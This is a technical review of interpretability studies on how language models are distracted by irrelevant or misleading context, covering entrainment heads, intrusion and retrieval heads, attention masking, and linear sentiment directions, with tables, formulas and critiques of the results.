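$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ln P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \ln P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\Big]$$

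where $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence that the model has already repeated. In one example, the context is "Paris is part of France." and the question is which country Tokyo is in.

Across 26 models from seven families, sentences became more likely as responses when they appeared in the prompt. For six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the natural log-probability per token rose by an average of 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. An increase of that size would make the six-token Paris sentence more than 180,000 times as likely. As with single words, the starting probability is usually so low that the sentence can remain an unlikely response.

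The measure mixes entrainment with ordinary induction. Once the model has repeated "Paris is part of", the prompt contains an exact match for those words, followed by "France". An induction head would make every token after the first more likely, even if models never copied without a cue. The sentence-level results therefore show how strongly models repeat text in general, and only the first token resembles the original test of entrainment.

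Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely. The true sentence stated the same kind of fact about a different subject, and the false sentence gave a wrong answer to the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

| Model | Entrainment | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy, true sentence | Accuracy, false sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 2.42 | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 2.32 | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
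| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 2.11 | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 2.14 | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 1.67 | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.48 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Instruction tuning greatly reduced the loss of accuracy but hardly changed entrainment. The tuned Llama model had as strong a tendency to repeat the sentence as the base model did, but adding a true sentence lowered its accuracy by 6 points instead of 35. A strong tendency to repeat the context therefore need not produce many wrong answers. Base models may also do badly because they only continue text, so they may treat the first sentence as the start of a list and write another statement like it instead of answering the question.

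Zhang and colleagues found tuned models less stable than base models, which seems to conflict with these results. However, they added long, meaningless text, whereas the contexts here are short sentences that suggest a specific wrong answer.

### Opinions

Liu and Chu repeated the experiment with 130 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about social, political and ethical matters. The context was an opinion on a different survey question, such as a statement about not wanting immigrants as neighbours before a question about the importance of family. They compared each answer with supportive and opposing statements on the question, and checked whether the context changed which kind the answer resembled more.

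| Model's answer without context | Unchanged after a supportive context | Unchanged after an opposing context |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 82.1% | 73.4% |
| Opposing | 54.9% | 63.6% |

In both rows, answers were about 9 points more stable when the context pointed in the same direction. Both conditions add a sentence, so the gap probably reflects the opinion in that sentence. A generally favourable or unfavourable attitude may carry over from the context to the answer, much as the lost keys might make someone's passion sound gloomier. But the contexts came from only five survey questions, and an automatic similarity score classified the answers, so the size of the gap could differ with other material.

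### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested whether scale reduces repetition in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a context raised the logit of a word it contained. Their counterfactual sentences contradict the right answer, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich." The last two columns show the right answer's average lead over the context word when the context is present.

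| Context | Rise in the context word's logit, smallest model | Rise, largest model | Right answer's lead, smallest model | Right answer's lead, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −5.53 | 1.03 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −4.09 | 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | 3.33 | 5.96 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | 5.54 | 8.24 |

As model size increased, entrainment fell for counterfactual and related contexts and rose for irrelevant and random ones. Entrainment fit power laws of the form $E(N) = aN^b$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For counterfactual contexts, $b$ is −0.33, so a model ten times as large has less than half the entrainment. For random contexts, $b$ is 0.22, so a model ten times as large has about 65% more. Six Pythia models showed the same pattern.

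The logits of irrelevant tokens rise more in larger models, which the paper describes as larger models being worse at ignoring them. This doesn't mean that larger models make more mistakes. They also recall the answers better, so the right answer's lead over a random word grew from 5.54 to 8.24, and an irrelevant word ends up further behind the right answer despite its larger gain.

Kukreja and colleagues attribute the split to two abilities that both improve with scale, copying from the context and filtering out claims that conflict with stored knowledge. In their account, filtering works only on meaningful text, but an irrelevant sentence such as "Dolphins are mammals" is both meaningful and true. It may matter more that the related and counterfactual words are plausible answers, such as other cities, while "mammals" is not. Larger models are better at ruling out a wrong city such as Munich.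 The study measured only outputs, so it can't show whether copying and filtering depend on different heads.

Liu and Chu found a somewhat different pattern in newer models. In the Qwen3 family, sentence-level entrainment from opinion statements unrelated to the question fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Entrainment from true factual sentences also fell, while entrainment from false ones rose slightly, whereas it fell steeply in Cerebras-GPT. One reason may be that the sentence measure includes induction copying, which doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

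The effect on responses that did not appear in the prompt was greater in larger models. When the prompt contained an opinion, the opposite opinion on the same subject also became more likely, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models of each family and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu infer that larger models rely less on the exact words of the context and more on its topic and style. Among Smilga's small models, leakage of associations mostly increased with model size, which fits this view. A test that counts only repeated words could therefore make a large model look less affected by irrelevant text than it is.

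### Separate heads for each kind of fact?

Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a task or relation, because each search selected a different set of heads. If so, switching off one fixed set would not prevent entrainment in a general assistant. They also acknowledge some overlap in what the sets do, and their results show that this overlap is substantial.

First, the search does not reliably select the same heads even for the same relation. Five more runs on capital cities selected between 60 and 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main experiment. For each pair of runs, Niu and colleagues divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.43, far above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance. But it is low enough that searches on two different relations would produce different sets even if one mechanism served both. Redundant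 heads could explain the variation between runs, since each run may select only some of the heads that do the same job.

Second, turning off the 36 heads found for capital cities also reduced entrainment in the other 14 relations. The table compares the effect of turning off these heads with the effect of turning off the heads the search chose for each relation, measured by the right answer's lead over the context word.

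| Relation | Lead, all heads on | Capital-city heads off | Relation's own heads off | Share of the gain from capital-city heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest city of a country | 8.68 | 13.27 | 13.35 | 98% |
| Continent of a landmark | 2.51 | 8.14 | 9.14 | 85% |
| Colour inside a fruit | 0.97 | 4.59 | 11.16 | 36% |
| Tool for a task | 4.70 | 6.53 | 12.31 | 24% |

Across all 14 relations, the capital-city heads produced on average about half as much improvement as each relation's own heads, although most relations had a larger set of heads than the capital-city set.

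Liu and Chu looked for shared heads by training a mask for each of 16 relations and keeping the heads that at least 8 of the masks switched off. These made up 2% to 4% of the heads in each of the six models. The changes in accuracy below are in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Entrainment | Accuracy, no context | Accuracy, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | −4.1 | −1.8 |
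| Chosen for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 | +1.4 |
| Shared across relations | 1.11 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

The shared heads account for about half of the entrainment, and removing them did the least damage to the model's answers to questions without context. Removing the heads chosen for each relation eliminated nearly all of the entrainment, but those heads probably included some that the model needs to recall facts.

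The context lowered accuracy by about 17 points, and neither removal restored much of that. Removing the shared heads recovered less than 4 points, and removing the relation's own heads recovered 1.4, even though almost no entrainment remained. Damage from the removal itself may have cancelled some of the benefit. But the result also suggests that much of the harm from these contexts comes from something other than the model's tendency to repeat words from them.

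### Shared heads with relation-specific additions

Zheng and Shi tested the specificity claim on 19 relations in four families: associations such as country and capital, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories. Each context was a true statement of the same form as the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They used one relation, one family or a mixture of all 19 to search for heads, and removed 80 heads each time. A recovery score of 1 means removing the heads restored the whole lead lost to the context.

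| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 found with all the relations mixed | 1.46 |
| 80 found with the tested relation | 1.40 |
| 80 found with the tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| 80 from the family search, excluding the shared heads | 0.96 |
| 40 shared, 20 from the family and 20 from the relation | 1.55 |

One shared set of heads worked about as well as 19 specialised sets (1.46 versus 1.40). The small difference doesn't show that shared heads are superior, since the specialised sets did better in two of the four families. The combined set scored highest, which suggests that the specialised heads add something the shared ones lack.

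Zheng and Shi also report that 75 of the 80 shared heads turned up in at least one of the 19 single-relation searches. However, 19 random sets of 80 heads would include about 63 of them, so the average overlap is stronger evidence. On average, a single-relation set contained about 33 of the shared heads, compared with 6 expected by chance. The 80 heads that turned up most often in these searches also mattered much more than rarely selected ones, with a recovery of 1.35 compared with 0.08 for a set of rarely selected heads.

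A third line of evidence comes from applying heads found on one relation to another. Heads from the tested relation increased the right answer's lead by 4.7 logits on average, heads from another relation in the same family by 3.2, and heads from a different family by 2.8. Heads from a different family therefore gave about 60% of the full benefit, close to the half that the capital-city heads gave in Niu and colleagues' data.

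Zheng and Shi conclude that each single-relation search finds a large shared part, a smaller part specific to the relation's family and another specific to the exact relation. In a regression, removing the shared part raised the lead by 2.9 logits, the family part by 1.0 and the relation part by 1.2. The method is somewhat biased towards the shared part, because it counts any head in both the shared set and a specialised one as shared. The main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

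The evidence favours this mixed account over fully separate heads for each relation. Niu and colleagues were right that the best set of heads depends on the relation, but their sets also differ because the search is unstable and some heads can substitute for others. Estimates of the size of the shared part still vary. Removing Liu and Chu's shared heads eliminated only half of the entrainment, while removing Zheng and Shi's worked as well as removing the specialised sets. Zheng and Shi removed 7.8% of the heads in Llama, while Liu and Chu removed at most 4%. Zheng and Shi also searched for the shared set directly, whereas Liu and Chu kept only heads that turned up in many separate searches.

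All three head studies relied mainly on contexts that state the same kind of fact as the question, and these contexts often contain a cue that an induction head could use. It is less certain whether the same heads matter as much after an unrelated sentence such as "Computers are useful." Kukreja and colleagues used unrelated text to select their intrusion heads, but they looked for a loss of support for the right answer rather than for repeated words.

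## Head-level evidence: why irrelevant text weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues report that placing "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. If every other logit stayed the same, this would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third of their previous value. The added sentence names no capital, so it suggests no alternative answer. Entrainment can explain why words about computers become more likely after it, but not why the logit of "Berlin" falls. The table gives the change in this logit for each class of context placed before the prompt.

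| Class | Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Related | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| Counterfactual | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

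These figures are for one question, and the averages over many facts are different. After a short irrelevant text, the right answer's logit fell on average by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.71 in Mistral-7B, but rose by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. Golden context raised it by only 0.5 to 1.0.

A fall in one logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged if the others fall equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Much of the fall after short texts was shared in this way. In Llama, these texts reduced the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor by only 0.28. Longer texts reduced the lead much more. After a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100 tokens, the right answer's logit fell by 1.88 and its lead by 1.20.

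The logit fell, then levelled off at about 50 tokens. If dilution were the only cause, it should have kept falling as attention spread over more words.

### From the added words to the last position

Kukreja and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text makes the model lose access to what it knows about Germany. They measured how strongly the MLPs' additions at the question's subject point towards words associated with that subject, compared with words associated with another subject. The additions favoured the subject's own associations, and irrelevant text barely changed this preference. The MLPs did the same at irrelevant words, adding computer-related material at "Computers". The residual stream therefore contained information about both the subject and the irrelevant words.

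Some heads then copy the irrelevant words to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. The researchers showed this by keeping a head's attention weights fixed and replacing the content it read at one word with that of another, which shifted the head's output towards the new word. When they removed the earlier cue, these heads kept 7% to 26% of their contribution to the copied word, compared with at most 4% for induction heads.

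Other heads, in the middle layers, attend to the answer when the context states it. These "relational readers" gave 19% to 27% of their attention to the right answer in a golden sentence and about 1% to unrelated filler. The contrast is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose heads that attended to golden answers and not to irrelevant text. But these heads also attended strongly to a city that appeared outside any statement about capitals, so they respond to the type of word as well as to the relation.

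If these reader heads mostly ignore "Computers", the irrelevant text must weaken the right answer in some other way. The researchers took all attention heads in the middle third of the layers and, at the last position only, replaced their outputs with those from a run on the question alone. They report that this restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit. The range excludes Qwen, where the short text caused no loss and the edit did not help after long texts. With golden context, the same edit removed 33% to 87% of the benefit, so it also blocks useful information.

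Blocking the same heads' attention to the added text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so most of the change in their outputs did not come from direct attention to that text. Earlier heads had probably already carried information from the added words into the question, altering the vectors that the middle heads took as input.

Irrelevant images seem to affect answers by a similar route. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text, about one image while five irrelevant ones were present. Blocking attention from the text to the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors they caused, while blocking attention between images corrected only 10%. More than 90% of the attention from the position that produced the answer went to text, so the images probably influenced the answer through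 the words of the question.

### The intrusion score

To find individual heads involved in the loss, Kukreja and colleagues combined two measurements, a head's attention to the irrelevant text and the fall in its direct support for the right answer. For a head $h$, the intrusion score is

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_h^{(i)} \max\left(0,\ \text{DLA}_h^{\text{alone}}(g_i) - \text{DLA}_h^{\text{irrelevant}}(g_i)\right)$$

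where $a_h^{(i)}$ is the share of attention that the last position gives to the irrelevant text in prompt $i$, $g_i$ is the right answer, and DLA is the direct logit attribution. The earlier toy head gave "Computers" a weight of 0.245, and its push towards "Berlin" fell from 2.64 to 2.00. Its score would be $0.245 \times 0.64 \approx 0.16$.

A high score doesn't show that the attention caused the fall. The score also ignores increases in support, so a head whose support rises on half the prompts and falls by the same amount on the other half still scores above zero. It is biased towards late heads, as direct attribution is in general. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads, which the paper calls intrusion heads, 17 were in the last third of the layers in Llama and 19 in Qwen.

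A more direct test of these 20 heads' importance is to replace their outputs with those from the question alone. After short texts, this recovered 24% of the lost logit in Llama and 18% in Mistral, while replacing control heads with similar scores recovered 7% and 11%. The intrusion heads therefore matter in both models, but most of the loss occurs elsewhere. In GPT-2 XL, replacing the intrusion heads' outputs recovered 93%.

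### Where the support is lost

A head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so we can split it into a part $P$ from the added text and a part $U$ from everything else. Kukreja and colleagues made this split for 20 high-scoring heads per model, after excluding the heads most involved in reading useful context. The table shows how a short irrelevant text changed these heads' combined direct support for the right answer. In the running example, the subject is "Germany" and the relation is "The capital of".

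| Model | From the added text | From the subject | From the relation | From the last position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.33 | −0.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.04 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −0.37 | −2.95 |

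As in the toy head, support for the right answer fell because the heads contributed less from the rest of the prompt, here the question and the last position. The added text itself contributed almost nothing against the right answer.

Diverted attention caused the loss in the toy head, but it does not explain the loss in every model. In Llama, the added text received 9% of these heads' attention, but 8 of those 9 percentage points had previously gone to the marker at the beginning of the prompt, a typical attention sink. In Mistral, the added text received 10%, all of it from the marker. The question kept nearly all its attention in both models, so the vectors that the heads read had probably changed. In GPT-2 XL, the added text received 25% of the attention, including 9 points from the relation words, so diverted attention is a more plausible cause there.

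The drop in the heads' direct contributions to the right answer's logit also doesn't match the drop in the logit itself. In Llama, the 20 heads' direct contribution fell by only 0.06, while the logit fell by 1.45. In GPT-2 XL, their contribution fell by 2.95, while the logit fell by only 0.38, so other components must have compensated for most of the loss.

Much of this weakening may come from adding any text at all, while the content of the text determines which other words gain support. When the researchers compared the irrelevant text with neutral filler of the same length, much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared, but the heads' increased support for words from the irrelevant text remained.

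### What masking a head's view does

Removing an intrusion head would also remove the support it still gives to the right answer, so Kukreja and colleagues leave the head in place. They block the last position's attention to the added text by setting the added words' attention scores to minus infinity before softmax.

Suppose the exponentials of the scores sum to $Z_P$ over the added text and $Z_U$ over everything else. The added text then gets a share $a = Z_P/(Z_P + Z_U)$ of the attention. Masking changes the weight of any remaining word with score $s$ from $e^s/(Z_P + Z_U)$ to $e^s/Z_U$, which is the old weight divided by $1 - a$. The head's output therefore changes from $P + U$ to

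$$o_{\text{masked}} = \frac{U}{1-a}, \qquad o_{\text{masked}} - o = -P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U$$

The mask removes the added text's contribution to the head's output and scales up the rest by $1/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of the head's attention that was on the added text. If $a = 0.3$, the factor is $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$, so the question's contribution grows by 43%.

For the toy head, masking "Computers" has the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt. In a real model, masking matches deletion less closely, because other heads may already have changed the question's vectors, and the mask enlarges those changes along with the useful content.

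On factual questions, the mask made little difference to the final answer in the stronger models. In Llama, masking 20 heads raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.006 after short texts and lowered it by 0.022 after long ones. In GPT-2 XL, masking raised it by 0.080 after short texts and 0.277 after long ones, which made the right answer 8% and 32% more likely.

### Recovery on four tasks

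The larger claims come from tests on maths problems and documents. Kukreja and colleagues used factual questions to select about ten heads per model, excluding heads that retrieve useful context, and masked the same heads on every task. The maths tests, GSM-IC and GSM-DC, contain irrelevant statements. HotpotQA requires combining facts from two Wikipedia passages, and PubMedQA asks about a medical abstract. The researchers gave both of these tests extra passages that did not help answer the question. The table shows the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

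| Task | About ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean-run patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

For every token the model generates, the clean-run patch replaces the whole vector at the last position with the one from a run without the distractors. Like the patches described earlier, it needs the prompt without the distractors, so it has no practical use. It also reveals little about where the distractors begin to weaken the right answer. In Llama, the patch is applied at layer 30 of 32, when the next token is nearly determined.

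Masking twenty heads recovered less than masking ten. The paper attributes this to heads in the larger set that process useful context. This is plausible, but a test of Llama's factual recall doesn't support it. Even with golden context, masking the twenty heads raised the right answer's logit by 0.16, compared with 0.01 for the ten.

The 57% average also needs some caution. In the appendix's comparison of all three interventions on the same settings, recovery for the ten heads on PubMedQA is 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%. The HotpotQA pattern is also odd. The table shows Llama's accuracy, which was 68% without added paragraphs.

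| Added paragraphs | No intervention | About ten heads masked | Clean-run patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| 6 | 22% | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 47% | 62% |

The mask did not change accuracy with four added paragraphs but raised it by 34 points with six. The masked model did better with more distraction, and Mistral did too, rising from 42% to 59%. The masked runs may have used more or different questions, which could explain part of the apparent gain. Every published HotpotQA and PubMedQA score without a mask is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 questions, while many of the masked scores are odd.

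### Retrieval heads and the overlap tests

A mask is useful only if it leaves the model able to read the context it needs. Much of that reading depends on retrieval heads, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified with a "needle in a haystack" test. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only from that sentence. A head copies a token if it attends most to that token in the hidden sentence and the model then outputs the same token. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies, the retrieval score is

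$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. In every model tested, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the 50 highest-scoring heads brought each model's score on the test below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. Without its retrieval heads, a model wrote fluent but invented answers. For instance, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about the best thing to do in San Francisco, although the hidden sentence recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park.

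Base models and their chat versions had similar retrieval heads, with retrieval scores correlated above 0.8. The score counts only literal copying, so it misses heads that help a model restate a passage in other words. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) adds that a fixed list of heads doesn't capture how retrieval changes as the model generates its answer.

Kukreja and colleagues used a different retrieval score, which weights a head's attention to the answer in a golden sentence by how strongly its output supports that answer. The 20 highest-scoring retrieval heads and the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads shared 3 to 6 heads, depending on the model. They call the two groups largely distinct, and most heads do appear in only one group, but the overlap is far above chance. Two random sets of 20 heads in Llama would share only about 0.4 heads on average. This is expected because both scores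 are higher for heads that attend to the context and affect the right answer.

The researchers then removed the shared heads from both groups and masked each group separately. The table shows the change in the right answer's logit.

| Model | Intrusion heads: golden context | Intrusion heads: long irrelevant context | Retrieval heads: golden context | Retrieval heads: long irrelevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
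| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | +0.07 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.08 | +0.05 | −0.28 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.03 | −0.37 | +0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.11 | +0.09 | −0.07 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.03 | +0.37 | −0.30 | +0.09 |

In Llama, Mistral and GPT-2 XL, masking the intrusion heads helped against irrelevant text, and with golden context it did much less harm than masking the retrieval heads did. In Qwen, masking the intrusion heads reduced support for the right answer with both kinds of context. In Pythia, it did slightly more harm with golden context than masking the retrieval heads did.

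A second comparison used the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities in Llama. None of them was among the top 20 intrusion heads. This doesn't show that the two groups are systematically separate, because randomly chosen groups of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average, and none about half the time.

### Competing answers from unrelated facts

Some unrelated sentences suggest a rival answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put an unrelated fact before questions of 39 kinds. Llama-3-8B answered "French" when asked for the original language of *A Secret*, but "Japanese" when the question followed the statement "Honda Civic, produced by Honda". The model seems to have combined the type of answer required, a language, with Honda's country.

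Added facts changed 38.3% of Llama's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, so average accuracy again understated how many answers changed. The researchers examined 500 candidate answers that appeared to come from the context and found that 71% were of the type the question called for and also reflected a recognisable feature of the unrelated fact. Changed answers were about as common in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.

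Cheng and colleagues converted the residual stream at the last position into logits after each layer to see how the wrong answer develops. In one example, the top candidate was "languages" in most layers from 16 to 23, then "English", and finally "Japanese". The model seemed to determine the type of answer before the specific answer.

They then used activation patching to trace two pathways, which they call competing circuits. They added noise to the vectors of either the question's subject or the unrelated fact, then restored the original values at one position and layer at a time. Information from the question's subject began to reach later positions from around layer 8, and information from the unrelated fact reached the last position from layer 17. Both pathways were active whichever answer the model gave, and the answer depended on their relative strength, especially in layers 17 to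 24.

To test causation, the researchers restricted attention in layers 17 and 24. In 1,000 cases where the unrelated fact had determined the answer, blocking information from that fact changed 465 answers to one based on the question. The average probability of the context-based answer fell by 12.4 points, compared with 4.5 points when the researchers intervened in two random layers. In the reverse test, blocking information from the question flipped 225 of 1,000 answers and lowered the question-based answer's probability by 8.4 points. This effect was less specific to the chosen layers, since intervening in random layers lowered the probability by 5.7 points.

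Competition between answers can explain "Japanese", but not a lower logit for "Berlin" after a sentence that offers no alternative answer. The intrusion account explains that case, so the two accounts are compatible. They are hard to compare in detail because Cheng and colleagues intervened on whole layers and didn't identify heads.

### Applying a mask in practice

In a preprint, Kukreja and colleagues ran their main tests on four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested the instruction-tuned version of one of these, Llama-3.1-8B. Intrusion scores ranked the heads in much the same order in both versions, with a correlation of 0.92, but only six of the ten heads they would mask were the same. In the tuned model, masking its ten heads raised the right answer's logit by 0.006 after short irrelevant texts and lowered it by 0.017 after long ones. Without further tests, these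 results give little reason to expect large gains from masking heads in a chat assistant.

Someone also has to specify which text the mask should block, and the irrelevant parts of a real prompt are rarely marked. When a prompt contained both a golden and an irrelevant sentence, masking the intrusion heads' attention to the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

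*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in tuned models answering medical exam questions. The researchers added remarks that were irrelevant to the patient but hinted at a wrong option. In one case, a remark that an aunt's parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers led the model to switch its answer to "teardrop cells". The researchers first tried switching off heads chosen by a learned mask, as in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, and then tried blocking attention to the remark in every head and layer. The table shows average accuracy for four models, which scored about 65% without any remark.

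| Intervention | Remark hints at a wrong option | Remark hints at the right option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | 78.5% |
| Selected heads switched off | 58.8% | 32.9% |
| Attention to the remark blocked | 64.4% | 65.0% |

With the selected heads switched off, the models avoided whatever option the remark suggested, even when it was right. The search for these heads had trained only on remarks that hinted at wrong options, so avoiding the hinted option was enough to succeed. Blocking the remark brought accuracy close to 65% whether the hint was right or wrong, as expected if the models ignored it. The selected heads were not the intrusion heads, and switching off a head is different from masking the tokens it can attend to, so the result doesn't refute the intrusion mask. But it shows that recovered accuracy alone can't prove that a model has learned to ignore a distractor.

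Hong and colleagues find the remark automatically by blocking each sentence in turn and picking the one whose removal most weakens the model's current answer. That sentence could describe an important symptom, so they block it only if the model's internal vectors for it differ enough from those for the rest of the case. In three models, this raised accuracy on questions with misleading remarks by 17 to 23 points and lowered it by about 2 points on questions without them. The method works only for multiple-choice questions and takes roughly 18 to 20 times as long as a single pass through the model.

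## Internal evidence on sentiment and emotion

The studies of how attention heads handle irrelevant text used facts, hints and arbitrary words, but not moods. Other researchers have looked for emotion inside models, but mostly where it matters to the task, as in a film review or a message from an upset user. Their work shows how a model represents a mood and how that mood can affect later words, and an explanation of expression leakage would need to cover both.

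### A direction for sentiment

Early work on this question used models that were small even at the time. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They wrote short film reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", followed by "Conclusion: This movie is".

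Their simplest method takes the average vector at the positive adjectives and subtracts the average vector at the negative ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} a_n$$

Here $a_p$ and $a_n$ are the residual-stream vectors at the adjectives in positive and negative reviews. After the resulting direction $v$ is scaled to length 1, the dot product $x \cdot v$ gives any vector $x$ a sentiment score, which is high for positive text and low for negative text.

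Four other methods found similar directions. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions also worked on ordinary web text, where the sign of an extreme score matched GPT-4's judgement of the word 78% to 89% of the time. The score also depends on context. In "You never fail", the score for "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers.

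To test whether the model uses this direction, Tigges and colleagues changed vectors along it and left everything else alone. Directional ablation removes the sentiment score, and directional patching replaces it with the score of a vector $x'$ from another prompt:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - (x \cdot v)\,v, \qquad x_{\text{patched}} = x + (x' \cdot v - x \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the vector at some word is $(1, -2)$, which has a score of −1. Ablation turns it into $(1.6, -1.2)$, with a score of 0. Patching in a score of +1 turns it into $(2.2, -0.4)$.

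In Pythia-1.4B, patching along the best direction reversed the model's verdict on every template review and on 53.5% of phrases from real reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with human ratings. The method that found this direction searches for the one that makes such patches most effective. The directions from the other four methods reversed only 12% to 17% of verdicts on real reviews, and a random direction reversed 0.6%. A single direction therefore affects the model's verdicts on natural text, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers choose the direction.

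### Mood gathered at punctuation

In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues found that some attention heads at the end of a review read sentiment directly from words such as "horrible". They also found an indirect route. Two heads in layer 7 copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the second "movie", a neutral word, and heads in layers 8 and 9 then read it from there. The whole circuit has nine heads. Changing only the sentiment score of its outputs at the adjective and verb reversed 58% of predictions, compared with 97% when the researchers changed those outputs completely.

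Tigges and colleagues call this gathering of information at a neutral word "summarization". They found more of it in Pythia-2.8B, using stories about two people. In one story, Carl hates parties and Jack loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model should favour "excited" over "nervous". Several attention heads at the second "Jack" and at "feels" attended mainly to the comma after the statement that Jack loves parties.

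To compare the comma with the words before it, the researchers held the attention weights fixed and replaced the attention heads' value vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed.

| Part of the story replaced | Fall in the right answer's margin |
|---|---|
| Preference phrases with their commas | 75% |
| Preference phrases without their commas | 38% |
| Commas only | 37% |

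The two commas mattered about as much as all the words in the phrases. In another test, the researchers ended each preference with a full stop and added irrelevant text after it, such as a remark about a red hat. They then divided the effect of replacing the full stops by the effect of replacing the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens after each preference | Effect of the full stops relative to the phrases |
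|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

As the distance grew, the model relied more on the full stops relative to the original words. This ratio doesn't show whether the mood's total effect became stronger or weaker.

The researchers also tested Pythia-2.8B on real reviews. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Guessing would give 50%.

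| Edit | Fall in margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction removed at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction removed at commas | 18% | 82% |
| Every comma's vector replaced with an average comma | 17% | 81% |

Removing random directions changed both measures by less than 1%. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), a later version of the paper, describes the effect at commas as close to half the total. This is true of accuracy, where commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost, but they account for only a quarter of the effect on the margin.

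This route could carry sentiment far from its source. In "I lost my keys on the way here. Her passion is", an early head could copy negative sentiment from "lost" to the full stop. A later head at "is" could then pick it up from the full stop without attending to "lost". A mask that hid only the emotional word would not block this. Masking the whole sentence would also fail if earlier heads had already copied the sentiment to "Her" or "passion".

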